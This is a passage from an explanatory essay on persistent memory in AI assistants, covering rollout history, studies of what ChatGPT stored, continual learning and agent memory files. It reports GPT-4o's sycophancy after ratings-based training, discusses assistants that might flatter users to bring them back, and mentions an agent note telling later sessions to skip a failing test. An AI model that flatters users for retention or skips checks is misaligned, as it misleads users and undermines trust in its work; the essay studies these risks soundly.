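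The evidence about large chat assistants is less direct. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the updated model was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with or flattered users at the expense of accuracy. Willison quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

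A thumbs-up rates a single reply, so this part of the training had a short horizon. In the business-plan example, honesty scored higher than flattery until return visits were counted. OpenAI's account suggests that, with real users, flattery can score higher even within the current session, so a perfectly myopic assistant could still be sycophantic.

Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports that OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That could help if the company asks people months later whether the advice was good, but it could make things worse if the company treats return visits as proof of satisfaction, because people also return to things they would rather give up.

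Later reporting suggests that return visits mattered a great deal at OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) investigated the company for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. According to Slashdot's summary of the investigation, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns about the model. Managers overruled the team when A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users, showed that people kept coming back. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* adds that daily and weekly return rates had become the decisive measures of success, and that OpenAI had trained updates to GPT-4o on millions of users' choices between pairs of answers.

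If these reports are right, OpenAI trained the model on reactions to single answers and used return visits to help decide what to release. This resembles the setup in Krueger's experiments, but the selection is much weaker, because a company compares a few versions before a release, while population-based training repeatedly compares many agents. Carlsmith also expects outer layers of selection to have less influence than the training that directly changes the weights. The accounts come largely from interviews with current and former employees, and they don't show how much each measure affected the final model.

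It is unclear whether GPT-4o itself had any goal beyond the session. A model could learn to agree warmly with people simply because they rated warm agreement more highly. Another model could flatter users with the goal of bringing them back. The two would write much the same thing in most conversations, and either could increase retention.

Testers could try to distinguish a habit of flattery from a goal of getting users to return by changing whether a return visit is possible. For example, a user might mention that she is closing her account tonight. A model with only the habit should flatter her as usual, while a model with the goal would have less reason to flatter her and more reason to persuade her to stay. One persuasive reply wouldn't show that the model has the goal, since a model can also imitate sales messages in its training data. Testers would need to see the difference across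 many situations, including some where pursuing the return visit lowered the immediate rating.

### What memory adds

Persistent memory makes a long-term goal easier to act on, though it doesn't lengthen a system's horizon by itself, as BoMAI shows. A stateless assistant with the goal of bringing users back would have to treat everyone much the same until they revealed something about themselves. With saved notes, it could flatter the users who responded to flattery and be blunt with those who preferred bluntness. It could also record the next step of a plan instead of having to work it out from whatever files or messages it happened to see.

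Memory also gives a model evidence that its actions have later effects. Suppose an assistant praises a user's business plan on Monday, and she comes back the next morning to discuss a loan. Normally, both events appear in Tuesday's context only if the assistant has memory, for example in the form of a note recording them. The model already knows in general, from its training data, why people return to those who flatter them, but the note shows that flattery may be working on this particular person.

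Third, memory gives developers a reason to reward an assistant for helping later sessions. A note that an assistant saves on Monday usually doesn't help that day. If the developer rewards each session separately, writing the note takes effort and earns no reward, just as Krueger's agent lost 0.5 reward at the present step by cooperating. To train an assistant to keep good notes, the developer can give Monday's session some of the credit for Tuesday's success, which extends the incentivized episode across both days. Alternatively, a judge can reward a note immediately if it looks useful for the future. That keeps the incentivized episode short but still trains the model to act for the sake of later sessions.

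Developers could try to limit the effect by rewarding only accurate answers in later sessions and ignoring whether the user comes back. But if they added up the rewards from all later sessions, each extra visit would increase the total, restoring the incentive to bring the user back. If they instead averaged the rewards over the sessions that actually happen, the score would also go up if people with difficult questions stopped coming. This is the same hidden incentive that Krueger and colleagues described in news recommenders.

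## How did assistants gain memory between 2024 and 2026?

The big chat assistants gained memory in small steps, and choosing what to remember became more automated. ChatGPT's first memory was a list of short notes. By summer 2026, a background process was summarizing users' old conversations.

### From a list of notes to "dreaming"

OpenAI began testing memory on 13 February 2024 with a small share of ChatGPT's free and paying users. A user could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details itself. In one OpenAI example, a user mentions that her toddler loves jellyfish, and ChatGPT later suggests a jellyfish in a party hat for the child's birthday card. OpenAI now dates the launch to April 2024. VentureBeat reported that the company extended memory around that time to all subscribers of the $20-a-month Plus plan outside Europe and South Korea. By September 2024, free users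 had it too, and ChatGPT had begun to show a notice when it updated a memory.

On 10 April 2025 ChatGPT began to draw on all of a user's past chats as well as the saved notes, first for Plus and Pro subscribers. In June free users got a lighter version that covered recent conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that the April upgrade was the first version of a method the company calls dreaming, in which a background process goes through old chats and selects what to keep. Some reports of harm to users date from the months after April 2025.

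Dreaming supplemented the saved notes for a year because it wasn't good enough to work alone. On 4 June 2026 OpenAI began releasing a redesign that relies on dreaming and shows users a summary of the information ChatGPT has about them, though some users can switch back to the old list. Subscribers in the United States got it first. OpenAI had cut the computing needed to serve free users to about a fifth, and said it wasn't practical to offer them a good enough version before that.

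In late 2024, Google's Gemini gained "Saved Info", which let users ask it to remember facts such as an allergy, according to Android Central's *Gemini app's 'personal context' uses your old chats for future, personalized answers*. In August 2025, Gemini began to use past chats without being asked. Meta AI, Microsoft's Copilot and xAI's Grok gained some form of memory in the first half of 2025.

From August 2025, Anthropic's Claude could look through past chats when users asked it to. A month later, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that users would no longer need to ask. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, the feature reached companies on the Team and Enterprise plans in September 2025, individual subscribers from October, and free users on 2 March 2026. On 25 August 2026, Anthropic extended the same memory to Cowork, a product that carries out longer office tasks.

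In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic changed how their assistants store memories, in opposite directions. OpenAI moved from a list of separate notes to a summary it continually rewrites. Five weeks later, Anthropic replaced a summary it had rewritten daily with separate entries, which Claude reads and updates during conversations. In both designs, the software usually selects what to record.

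### What the companies switched on, and why

Google was the most direct about its default. *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* states that the setting for past chats is on unless the user turns it off. OpenAI's announcements explain how to turn memory off and how the April 2025 upgrade treats people who had already opted out, which implies that memory was on for everyone else. The redesigned memory is off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in a version of ChatGPT Enterprise for regulated work.

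Anthropic started more cautiously. Its *Bringing memory to teams at work* told the first users to enable the feature in their settings and said the company would keep testing memory before expanding access. By August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, memory was on by default for free users and individual subscribers, but members of Team and Enterprise organizations still had to turn it on themselves.

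The default matters more for memory than for many other settings, because a user who never opens the settings page still builds up a record. All three companies let users start a chat that adds nothing to memory, but users have to remember to do this before they type.

The companies gave much the same reason for adding memory, which was to save people from repeating themselves. Google compared the result to working with a partner "who's already up to speed". Anthropic aimed its first version at work, giving examples such as a sales team tracking a client across several deals. It kept a separate memory for each project so that details from one client's work would not appear in another's. In 2024 OpenAI wrote mostly about convenience, but by 2026 it described memory as central to "knowing you, helping you, and doing more for you."

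OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that memory raised new safety questions, and none of the announcements presents it as a safety feature. In 2024 OpenAI said it was steering ChatGPT away from recording sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked it to.

### How one fact reaches a later conversation

Suppose a user tells ChatGPT in May that she is going to Singapore for work in July. For this fact to affect a conversation in September, the software has to select it, combine it with what is already stored, retrieve it and insert it into the new context. OpenAI uses a similar trip in its own examples. It hasn't published in detail how its process makes each choice.

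In the 2024 system, the model selected facts during the conversation and saved them by sending notes to the "bio" tool that Willison described. If the user said "remember I'm going to Singapore", the model would probably save a note, but it could easily miss a passing remark. With dreaming, the background process can later find that remark in the old chat. Company policy also affects what is saved. Claude can store a trip to Singapore, but by default it doesn't store topics such as health, religion or politics. It never stores government identity numbers or immigration status, even for users who have turned on sensitive topics.

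Over the next few weeks the user asks about flights, says that she needs a hotel with strong air conditioning, and mentions that she likes photographing wildlife. Consolidation turns these scattered remarks into a short passage about the trip, which requires choosing what to leave out. The original chats might run to 20,000 tokens and the passage to 50, so the passage takes up much less space in a context.

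OpenAI says that dreaming can update a memory as time passes, even if the user says nothing new about the subject. In August, for example, it can revise "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". The older notes went stale. In OpenAI's example, a user who is back home in California asks on a Saturday evening for take-out that is still open. An assistant with a stale note tells him that it is 5:19 on Sunday morning in Singapore and recommends a 24-hour McDonald's delivery service there.

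OpenAI tested three versions of ChatGPT's memory on recalling facts, following preferences and accounting for the passage of time. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that, between the 2025 and 2026 systems, scores rose from 67.9 to 82.8 percent for factual recall, from 55.3 to 71.3 percent for following preferences, and from 52.2 to 75.1 percent for accuracy over time. OpenAI wrote and scored these tests itself, so they are better evidence that memory improved than of how often users encounter errors. Even on these tests, the 2026 system failed about a quarter of the questions whose right answer had changed over time.

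Retrieval comes next. In September the user asks for a dinner recommendation near home. OpenAI says that ChatGPT looks for relevant context in a user's history only when that is likely to improve the answer. Her home town is relevant, and the Singapore trip probably isn't. If she asks instead for "noodles like the ones I had in July", the software has to find the trip even though her message doesn't mention Singapore. The 2024 system hardly needed retrieval, because its notes appeared in the context of later conversations whatever the subject.

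Finally, the software inserts what it found into the context, along with her request. That could be just the sentence "The user went to Singapore in July 2026", without the May conversation it came from.

We can write the four steps compactly. Let $T_k$ be the transcript of session $k$, $M_k$ the store after that session, and $q_{k+1}$ the next request. Then

$$M_k = W(M_{k-1}, T_k), \qquad c_{k+1} = \big(R(M_k, q_{k+1}),\; q_{k+1}\big)$$

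The writing function $W$ selects and consolidates memories, $R$ retrieves them, and the pair on the right is the new context after insertion. Since $W$ takes the old store as an input, a remark from the first session can still affect the four-hundredth, even if no software opens the first transcript again. A mistake that $W$ writes to the store in June can likewise be part of its input in July.

The move from separate notes to a summary makes $M_k$ harder for users to inspect. With the 2024 list, users could read each note ChatGPT had saved. OpenAI warns that the newer summary page is a high-level view and may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use. Below some replies, ChatGPT also lists the chats, files or emails that contributed, but OpenAI says this list may not show every factor either.

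### Memory files for agents

Agents that work on long tasks often use a simpler kind of memory, a folder of text files. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on a user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. Reece (2026) notes that OpenClaw and OpenAI's coding agent Codex both keep their memory in Markdown, a plain-text format. He considers this fairly transparent, because the user can open the files in any text editor.

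OpenClaw's documentation describes several files that the agent uses. USER.md holds facts about the owner, and SOUL.md describes the agent's character and limits. The agent also keeps a dated log for each day and a file of longer-lasting notes, MEMORY.md. Its standing instructions are to read SOUL.md, USER.md and the logs for today and yesterday at the start of each session. It reads MEMORY.md only in private conversations with its owner, so that personal details don't come up in a group chat.

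The Singapore trip would go through the same four steps here, but the owner can watch them. The agent writes a line about the trip in Tuesday's log. A few days later it reviews recent logs and copies the line into MEMORY.md, perhaps merging it with a note about hotels. The agent then reads that file at the start of every private session, so it doesn't have to guess whether the trip is relevant, but the line takes up space even in a session about a tax return.

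When a long session nearly fills the context window, OpenClaw also prompts the model to save anything worth keeping to files before the software summarizes the older messages. The files therefore connect the parts of one long task as well as separate sessions. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) introduced a similar feature for agents on long-running tasks, a memory tool that lets Claude read and edit files that the developer stores.

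An agent's files can contain instructions to the agent itself, unlike a list of facts about a customer. The agent might note that a certain test always fails and should be skipped, and the next session may follow that advice without knowing why an earlier one wrote it. OpenClaw's agent can even edit SOUL.md. The owner can read all of this, but when a file grows every day, someone has to keep reading it to know what it contains.

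### What ChatGPT wrote down about 80 people

Companies don't usually let outsiders see what their assistants remember, but European law gives people a right to a copy of their own data. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) used this right to study 80 ChatGPT users, mostly from the United States and Europe, who each had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. The participants, recruited through the crowdsourcing site Prolific, requested their data from OpenAI and donated it. The files contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the 80 people.

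To find out who had initiated each entry, the researchers searched the message just before it for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget". Only 84 messages, or 4 percent, contained such a request, and ChatGPT saved the other 96 percent of entries without a command that the search could detect. The search can miss requests phrased differently, such as "from now on, call me Sam", so the true share may be somewhat higher, but it would have to be many times higher to change the finding that ChatGPT initiated most entries.

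Most of these entries were saved without an instruction to remember them, which fits poorly with OpenAI's 2026 description of saved memories as relying on strong cues, such as a request to remember something. But OpenAI had said from the start that ChatGPT could pick up details on its own, so this doesn't show that the company broke a promise.

Dash and colleagues then used GPT-4o to label what the entries contained. It labelled 28 percent of entries as containing personal data, as European law defines it, and 7 percent as falling in the law's special categories, which include health, religion and sexual orientation. Thirty-five percent of participants had health information saved in memory. Seven percent of the 2,050 entries is about 140, so even if all 84 requests had concerned sensitive subjects, ChatGPT would still have saved dozens of sensitive entries without a detected command, despite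 OpenAI's policy of steering it away from doing so. The labels are uncertain, however, because when two of the researchers labelled a sample of 100 entries by hand, GPT-4o's labels matched theirs only 74 percent of the time on average.

The model also labeled 52 percent of entries as containing psychological information, and its agreement with the human labels for this category was 93 percent. The figure of 52 percent is less alarming than it sounds because the category includes desires, which cover ordinary preferences and goals, as well as emotions and beliefs. Desires appeared in 73 percent of the psychological entries. Some entries were much more intimate. One recorded that a user feared failure, particularly in major career decisions, and another that a user had been lonely despite having friends and family.

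Most memory entries were faithful to what people had said. GPT-4o, judging with access to the user's history, rated 77 percent as directly stated or fairly paraphrased, 14 percent as logical inferences, 5 percent as weakly supported and 4 percent as unsupported. Some of the low ratings were mistaken because the information came from an uploaded file that the judge couldn't see. In other cases, ChatGPT had inferred too much. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, but the user might have been choosing a present for a friend.

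A larger study found almost the same split between requested and automatic entries in very different countries. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined 7,051 entries from 766 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They found an explicit command before only 4.64 percent of entries, even after allowing for spelling mistakes and searching in several languages.

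Their health findings are harder to use. They report health disclosures in 41 percent of entries, but most of these were details such as age or occupation, and the same model rated 82 percent of all entries as posing no health-privacy risk. The share with high or extreme risk was nearly identical for memory entries (3.63 percent) and conversations (3.62 percent), which doesn't support their argument that memory disproportionately keeps the riskiest material.

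Both studies cover the older saved notes, not the 2026 redesign. OpenAI designed dreaming to capture context without explicit requests, so the share of memories that users asked for probably has not risen.

### Learning in the weights instead

All these systems leave the model itself as it was. Continual learning would change it. In the simplest version, the developer trains the model on a new transcript $T$ by adjusting the weights:

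$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta; T)$$

Here $L$ measures how badly the model predicts the text of $T$, the gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ gives the direction of change in each weight that would increase that error, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size. The training program repeats this until the model predicts the text well. Each step can slightly change billions of weights.

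This makes the result much harder to read than a note. Anyone can understand "User is vegetarian" and notice when it is out of date. After a weight update, a tester can ask the model whether the user is vegetarian, but a correct answer doesn't reveal what else the update changed. The update might also have made the model more likely to assume that other people are vegetarian.

Undoing an update to the weights is also harder than deleting a wrong note, which leaves the other notes intact. A developer can remove one conversation from the weights by restoring a copy from before the update, but this also removes everything the model has learned since. If the mistake came in session 40 and the user is now on session 300, the developer would have to repeat the training for the 260 later sessions. Training the model to give a different answer is quicker but may only hide the old information.

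Suppose an assistant keeps recommending vegetarian restaurants to a man who eats meat, and the developer wants to know why. If the memory is stored as text, the developer can remove the suspect note $m$, run the request $c$ again many times, and compare $P_\theta(\cdot \mid m, c)$ with $P_\theta(\cdot \mid c)$. If the recommendations change, the note was a cause. To run the same test on a conversation the model was trained on, the developer would have to train a second model without it. Researchers can estimate the answer without retraining, but only approximately.

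Consolidation removes some of the advantage of text. When a background process has summarized 200 chats in one paragraph, a sentence in that paragraph may have no single source, and deleting one of the chats may not change the sentence. The paragraph is still readable, and the developer can still test what happens without it. But finding out how a false sentence got into the summary could require running the consolidation again.

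For developers, the more immediate obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old knowledge when they learn something new. Two methods from 2025 show how much progress researchers had made on the problem.

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model on notes it wrote itself. The model read a passage and wrote out the facts that follow from it, and a training program updated its weights on those notes. It then answered questions without seeing the passage, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for notes that led to better answers. Training on the passage alone gave 33.5 percent correct answers, hardly better than no training. Training on the model's own notes gave 47.0 percent, slightly more than training on notes from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. But over many successive updates, the model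 gradually got worse at questions about earlier passages.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) addressed forgetting more directly in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. Their model contains a large table of memory slots, and each token uses only a few of them. To teach the model new facts, they updated only the slots that the new text used unusually often compared with ordinary training text. They measured forgetting by the drop in the model's score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions. The score fell by 89 percent when they updated all the weights, by 71 percent with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, and by 11 percent with the sparse method. The model learned the new facts as well with the sparse method as with the other two.

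In principle, changing so few slots would also make an update easier to undo, because a developer could save the slots' old values and restore them. But the slots are still lists of numbers that nobody can read as sentences, and a loss of 11 percent is a lot for a product that might learn something every day. Adding a line to a text file doesn't reduce the model's general knowledge.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not announced that they update weights for individual users of their chat assistants. Dreaming, which OpenAI says lets ChatGPT "learn from many conversations", rewrites stored context. The writer Gwern Branwen had earlier interpreted the April 2025 upgrade as retrieval plus a summary rather than further training. If users leave the "Improve the model for everyone" setting on, OpenAI may train its shared models on their chats and remembered information.

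## What does continuity add when people work with an assistant?

In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Herd (2025) explains why companies will want assistants that remember by comparing an assistant without memory to a skilled worker who can no longer form new memories. People with this very rare condition, dense anterograde amnesia, keep their old knowledge and skills, and could do simple office tasks by following written instructions. But they would be hard to employ, because almost every job has details that the instructions leave out. Someone who enters data all day starts to recognise the common errors, and a supervisor can tell them once to check that two fields aren't reversed. The amnesic worker's supervisor would have to write down that and every other special case. Herd says that people who build agents already work this way and reportedly find it maddening.

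Herd adds that a company may have to pay for the same work twice if an agent keeps no record of it. An agent might spend an hour working out why a program won't start, then have to repeat that work the next week, and it may not find the answer the second time.

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) describes the same problem from experience. Patel hosts a podcast and had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce it, but he still hired a human to edit his transcripts. When he wrote an essay with a model, its first few paragraphs were bad, so he rewrote them and showed it the result. Its suggestions then became good, but when the session ended, it lost what it had picked up about his style. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and writing better instructions for the next. He argues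 that no instructions would be good enough, because people learn to play by trying, listening and adjusting.

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, went further in 2025 and proposed agents that keep learning over long streams of experience and pursue long-range goals, as people do. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* reports on their essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which criticizes today's agents for learning from short snippets of interaction and carrying little or nothing from one to the next. *AI has grown beyond human knowledge, says Google's DeepMind unit* quotes them as saying that such an agent "aims exclusively for outcomes within the current episode".

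This proposal combines memory with continual learning and longer-term goals. Patel also wants continual learning, but he doesn't ask for longer-term goals. Persistent memory stored as text provides neither, so it can give users only part of what these writers describe. It might still save users from repeating themselves and help an assistant learn a project's unwritten rules, learn from corrections, and keep track of a long task.

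### Repeated explanations and corrections

*MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent is more helpful when it remembers a user's preferences. A language model played the user, who had a problem to solve, which the agent couldn't see, and three preferences about how the agent should answer, such as keeping replies to three sentences or ending with a suggestion. The simulated user kept a draft answer and updated it only when a reply was both helpful and in the preferred style. Otherwise it told the agent what to change. After each session, the agent with memory wrote notes on what the user seemed to want, and the software put them in the context of later sessions.

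Each of 100 simulated users worked through 20 problems from each of five sets, which covered mathematics, logic, medicine and general knowledge. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, users ended with the right answer in 41.8 percent of sessions without memory and 46.4 percent with it. The number of times users had to correct the agent's style fell from 2.98 to 1.96 per session with memory. Most of this reduction appeared within the first five sessions.

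The benefit depended on what the notes contained. Mem0, an existing memory system that mostly stores facts, raised the share of right answers by only 1.5 points. Qwen-2.5-7B, a smaller model, did slightly worse with memory than without it. After the researchers trained it to write better notes, it did 3.4 points better than with no memory.

The simulated users were fussier than real people. They learned nothing from a correct answer in the wrong style, which made remembering the style more valuable than usual. When the users had no preferences, the same agent got them to the right answer about 62 percent of the time. Adding preferences lowered that rate by roughly 20 points, and memory still recovered fewer than five of those points.

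Mehri and colleagues also ran a study with 19 people, mostly from computing backgrounds, who followed assigned preferences over three sessions. By the third session, the median coding conversation took 6 turns with memory and 10 without. Participants described the agents with memory as more personal and better at handling vague requests. They also found preferences carried over less well when the sessions moved between writing, mathematics and code.

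These results partly answer Patel's complaint, because a correction in one session improved later ones without any change to the model's weights. But a preference like "use bullet points" is easy to write down. Patel's editors had learned what excites him and what his audience likes, and it is much less clear that a page of notes could teach an assistant that.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

Second Thoughts compares handing a task to a new employee with handing it to a colleague of ten years. Even if the new employee is just as experienced, they need more explanation and more time because they don't know how the company does things. Some of that knowledge comes to mind without anyone looking for it. When a cable technician is due to visit, a person might remember that the last one had trouble parking, a detail nobody would think to include in a guide to fixing the cable box.

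Software projects are full of such knowledge, and GitHub (2026) built a memory for its Copilot agents to collect it. In one example, an agent reviewing an experienced developer's work notices that she changed the same version number in three files. It saves a note that the three must match, citing the relevant lines and giving the reason. If a newcomer later changes only one of the files, the agent can point out the other two. Before using a note, an agent is supposed to check the lines the note cites and save a corrected note if the code has changed.

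GitHub tested memory for its coding and code review agents by giving it to some customers and not others. Developers accepted 90 percent of the coding agent's proposed changes with memory, compared with 83 percent without it. For the code review agent, the share of comments that got positive feedback rose from 75 to 77 percent. GitHub is reporting on its own product, and it says both differences are highly statistically significant but doesn't give the number of changes or the length of the test.

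Developers deciding whether to accept a change consider whether the code works, but they may also care whether it follows the project's naming rules or puts files where their colleagues expect them. The acceptance rate is therefore a reasonable measure of whether an agent has learned the project's unwritten rules, though a change can follow all of them and still contain a bug.

### Keeping track of a long task

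People organise large tasks partly by remembering particular events, such as finishing one step or learning that another must wait. Psychologists call this episodic memory. Herd argues that agents will need something like it, because otherwise they can lose track of which parts of a job they have done.

The evidence here is weaker. Mehri and colleagues gave users a new problem in every session, and GitHub counted separate changes, so neither test followed one task over many sessions. Models have also got much better at long tasks without the kind of memory Herd had in mind. METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete tasks of about an hour half the time, and by May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Herd had already cautioned that METR's tasks may happen to need little memory. A 16-hour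 task with clear instructions is different from a six-month project where the client keeps changing her mind.

Patel describes working out improvements to a program with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. After the software replaced the long session with a summary, the agent often undid an improvement because the summary left out why they had made it. GitHub's notes have a separate field for the reason, which should make this mistake less likely.

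A long task also needs a memory that the agent can edit. Second Thoughts points out that a chat history that software only adds to can't serve as a to-do list, because finished items stay there for good. Agents such as OpenClaw, which keep their notes in ordinary files, can cross items off.

### Would written notes do just as well?

A user could get many of these benefits from a stateless assistant by keeping a page of notes and pasting it into each new session. She would know what the assistant had in its context, and could leave the page out to start fresh. If this works nearly as well as persistent memory, the case for having software choose what to remember is much weaker.

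Mehri and colleagues included a version of this test. They gave one group of agents a written list of the user's preferences at the start of every session. Averaged over the five sets of problems, the results for Llama-3.3-70B were:

| | No memory | Agent's own notes | Written list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 41.8% | 46.4% | 46.3% |
| Corrections per session | 2.98 | 1.96 | 1.61 |
| Messages per session | 16.0 | 14.5 | 14.2 |

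An agent given the full list of preferences answered as accurately as one with memory and needed fewer corrections. Part of its advantage was having the list from the first session, when the agent with memory had no notes yet. Mehri and colleagues instead emphasize that an agent starting with nothing could match one that had the full list. They think its notes made up the difference by recording when each preference applied and how to satisfy it. For a user who knows what she wants, though, the list is an easy substitute for memory. Participants in the smaller study also said that learned preferences worked less well than ones they had just restated.

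Pasting in old conversations would be a poor substitute for an agent's own notes. On medical questions, an agent using Llama-3.3-70B got 50.0 percent right with its own notes, 45.8 percent with no history and 44.1 percent with the full history of its sessions. The notes averaged about 216 tokens and the histories about 21,700. Llama-3.3-70B is an old model, and newer ones may cope better with long contexts.

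Many software projects already contain written notes for coding agents, in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that the agent receives at the start of each session. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such a file. The agents did each task with the developers' file, without it, and with a file that an agent had generated by looking through the project. Tests hidden from the agents then checked the code.

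The developers' files improved the success rate by 2.4 percent on average, which could easily be chance. The generated files lowered it by 2 percent, which could also be chance, and raised the cost of running the agents by 23 percent. But the agents did follow the instructions in the files. When a file mentioned uv, a Python package manager, agents used it 1.6 times per task, and otherwise they almost never did. Descriptions of how the project was organised didn't help agents find the right files sooner.

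Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran a smaller test with newer models and got a similar result. Claude Code passed 53 percent of its runs without the project's notes and 56 percent with them, while OpenAI's Codex went from 59 to 57 percent. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the study couldn't reliably detect even a large effect, so it doesn't rule out a gain the size of GitHub's. Its account of the failures is more informative, because it includes two near misses that a page of facts about the project would not have prevented. In one, the agent built the whole feature but introduced a bug. In the other, it renewed a login only after a request had failed, when the task called for renewing it in advance.

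Notes could still save time. One project's file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the full set an average of 3.7 times per attempt without the warning and 2.4 times with it, and the average attempt fell from 45 minutes to 34. Khatri found this in only five tasks, while looking for explanations after the main analysis, so it needs repeating. But it is the kind of saving Herd describes, where an agent doesn't have to rediscover what somebody has already found out.

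These studies seem to conflict with GitHub's 7-point gain, probably in part because they measured different things. Hidden tests check whether code works, and notes don't make an agent a better programmer. Developers deciding whether to accept a change also consider whether it follows their conventions, and both studies found that written instructions affect how agents handle conventions. The notes also differed. An agent that generates a file by reading the project mostly records what the next agent could read for itself, while GitHub's agents recorded what they had learned during earlier work. GitHub doesn't say how many of the projects in its test already had instruction files, so we can't tell from its figures how much memory adds to a good instruction file.

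Written notes almost completely remove the need for repeated explanation, as long as the user's preferences are stable and she can put them into words. Notes can also record a project's unwritten rules once somebody has noticed them, but experienced people often follow such rules without thinking about them. The user has to update the notes every time she corrects the assistant, and she is most likely to forget when she is busy. Notes are least practical for long tasks, because they have to change as the work does. The user can ask the assistant to keep them up to date, but then the assistant has persistent memory again, in a form that she can read.

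### Warning signs in separate conversations

Safety can't depend on notes from the user, because someone who wants to misuse an assistant won't supply a record of what they asked before, and someone in distress may not think to mention earlier conversations. Suppose a man tells an assistant on Monday that he wants to hurt a former colleague, and on Thursday opens a new chat to ask how to find out where a person parks. A stateless assistant receives only the question about parking, which is harmless in most contexts.

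OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, which are short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about signs of suicide, self-harm or intent to harm others. OpenAI keeps each summary for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses it only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. ChatGPT can then respond more carefully, for example by refusing to give details or by trying to calm the situation.

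OpenAI tested the feature on simulated high-risk cases that it designed to be difficult, each spread over several conversations. It reports that safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 52 percent in cases of harm to others and by 39 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm. It doesn't give the starting rates or say whether the improvements are relative or in percentage points. If the starting rate for harm to others was 40 percent, for example, the new rate could be either 61 or 92 percent.

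The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. For example, a novelist who asks about poisons for a plot might get evasive answers for weeks if a summary leaves out the novel. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in which responses users preferred in everyday chats, but it doesn't report how often the summaries cause wrong refusals. Someone can also avoid the check by using a second account or another company's assistant.

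OpenAI says that safety summaries are not a general memory of the user. This suggests that a company could watch for danger across conversations without storing a user's hobbies and family news. Detecting distress is a reason to keep some information for a while, but it doesn't justify everything that ChatGPT's ordinary memory keeps.

Memory might also make it easier to hold an assistant to what it said before. If it told a user in March that her savings plan was sound and tells her in May that it is reckless, a record of the March advice would let it explain what had changed. She could also find that advice by reopening the old chat, and a transcript is better evidence than the assistant's summary of it. Holding a company responsible depends on someone keeping an accurate record that the user or an investigator can read, but the assistant doesn't need access to it.

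An assistant that remembers corrections can avoid repeating a dangerous mistake. If a user tells it that her pharmacist has corrected its advice about her medicines, a saved note can keep it from giving her the same advice next month. This only works if the note is correct, because the assistant can repeat a stored error just as easily. The note also doesn't protect other users who take the same medicines.

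## How do stored memories change the answers a user gets?

Even an accurate memory can make an answer worse if the assistant uses it where it isn't relevant. Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer and city council member in Utah, was planning summer travel with ChatGPT when he told it that he and his wife were divorcing. He told the Wall Street Journal that over the following weeks and months, ChatGPT kept steering unrelated conversations back to his marriage. He complained to the chatbot, but recalled that it "wouldn't let go of it". Futurism, which retells his story, also mentions a British immigrant to the United States to whom ChatGPT kept recommending British-style pubs.

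This is cross-domain leakage, in which a stored fact from one part of a user's life affects an answer about another. Del Rosario could spot the leak because he knew his divorce had nothing to do with his question. Stored memories can also make an assistant more sycophantic, which is harder for users to notice because an answer that agrees with them looks like a good one.

### Why a note about the user changes the answer

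When software puts a note $m$ into the context with a request $c$, the model has to work out from the text alone whether the note is relevant. In most human writing, a detail beside a question is relevant to it, so a model trained on that writing may tend to use the note.

A note can also be evidence of what the user wants to hear. Training on users' ratings can give a model an incentive to flatter, but to flatter someone it has to guess her opinion. Let $u$ be an opinion the user might hold, and $R(y,u)$ the rating that a person with that opinion would give the answer $y$. A model whose training favoured highly rated answers will tend towards the $y$ with the highest value of

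$$\sum_u P(u \mid m, c)\, R(y, u)$$

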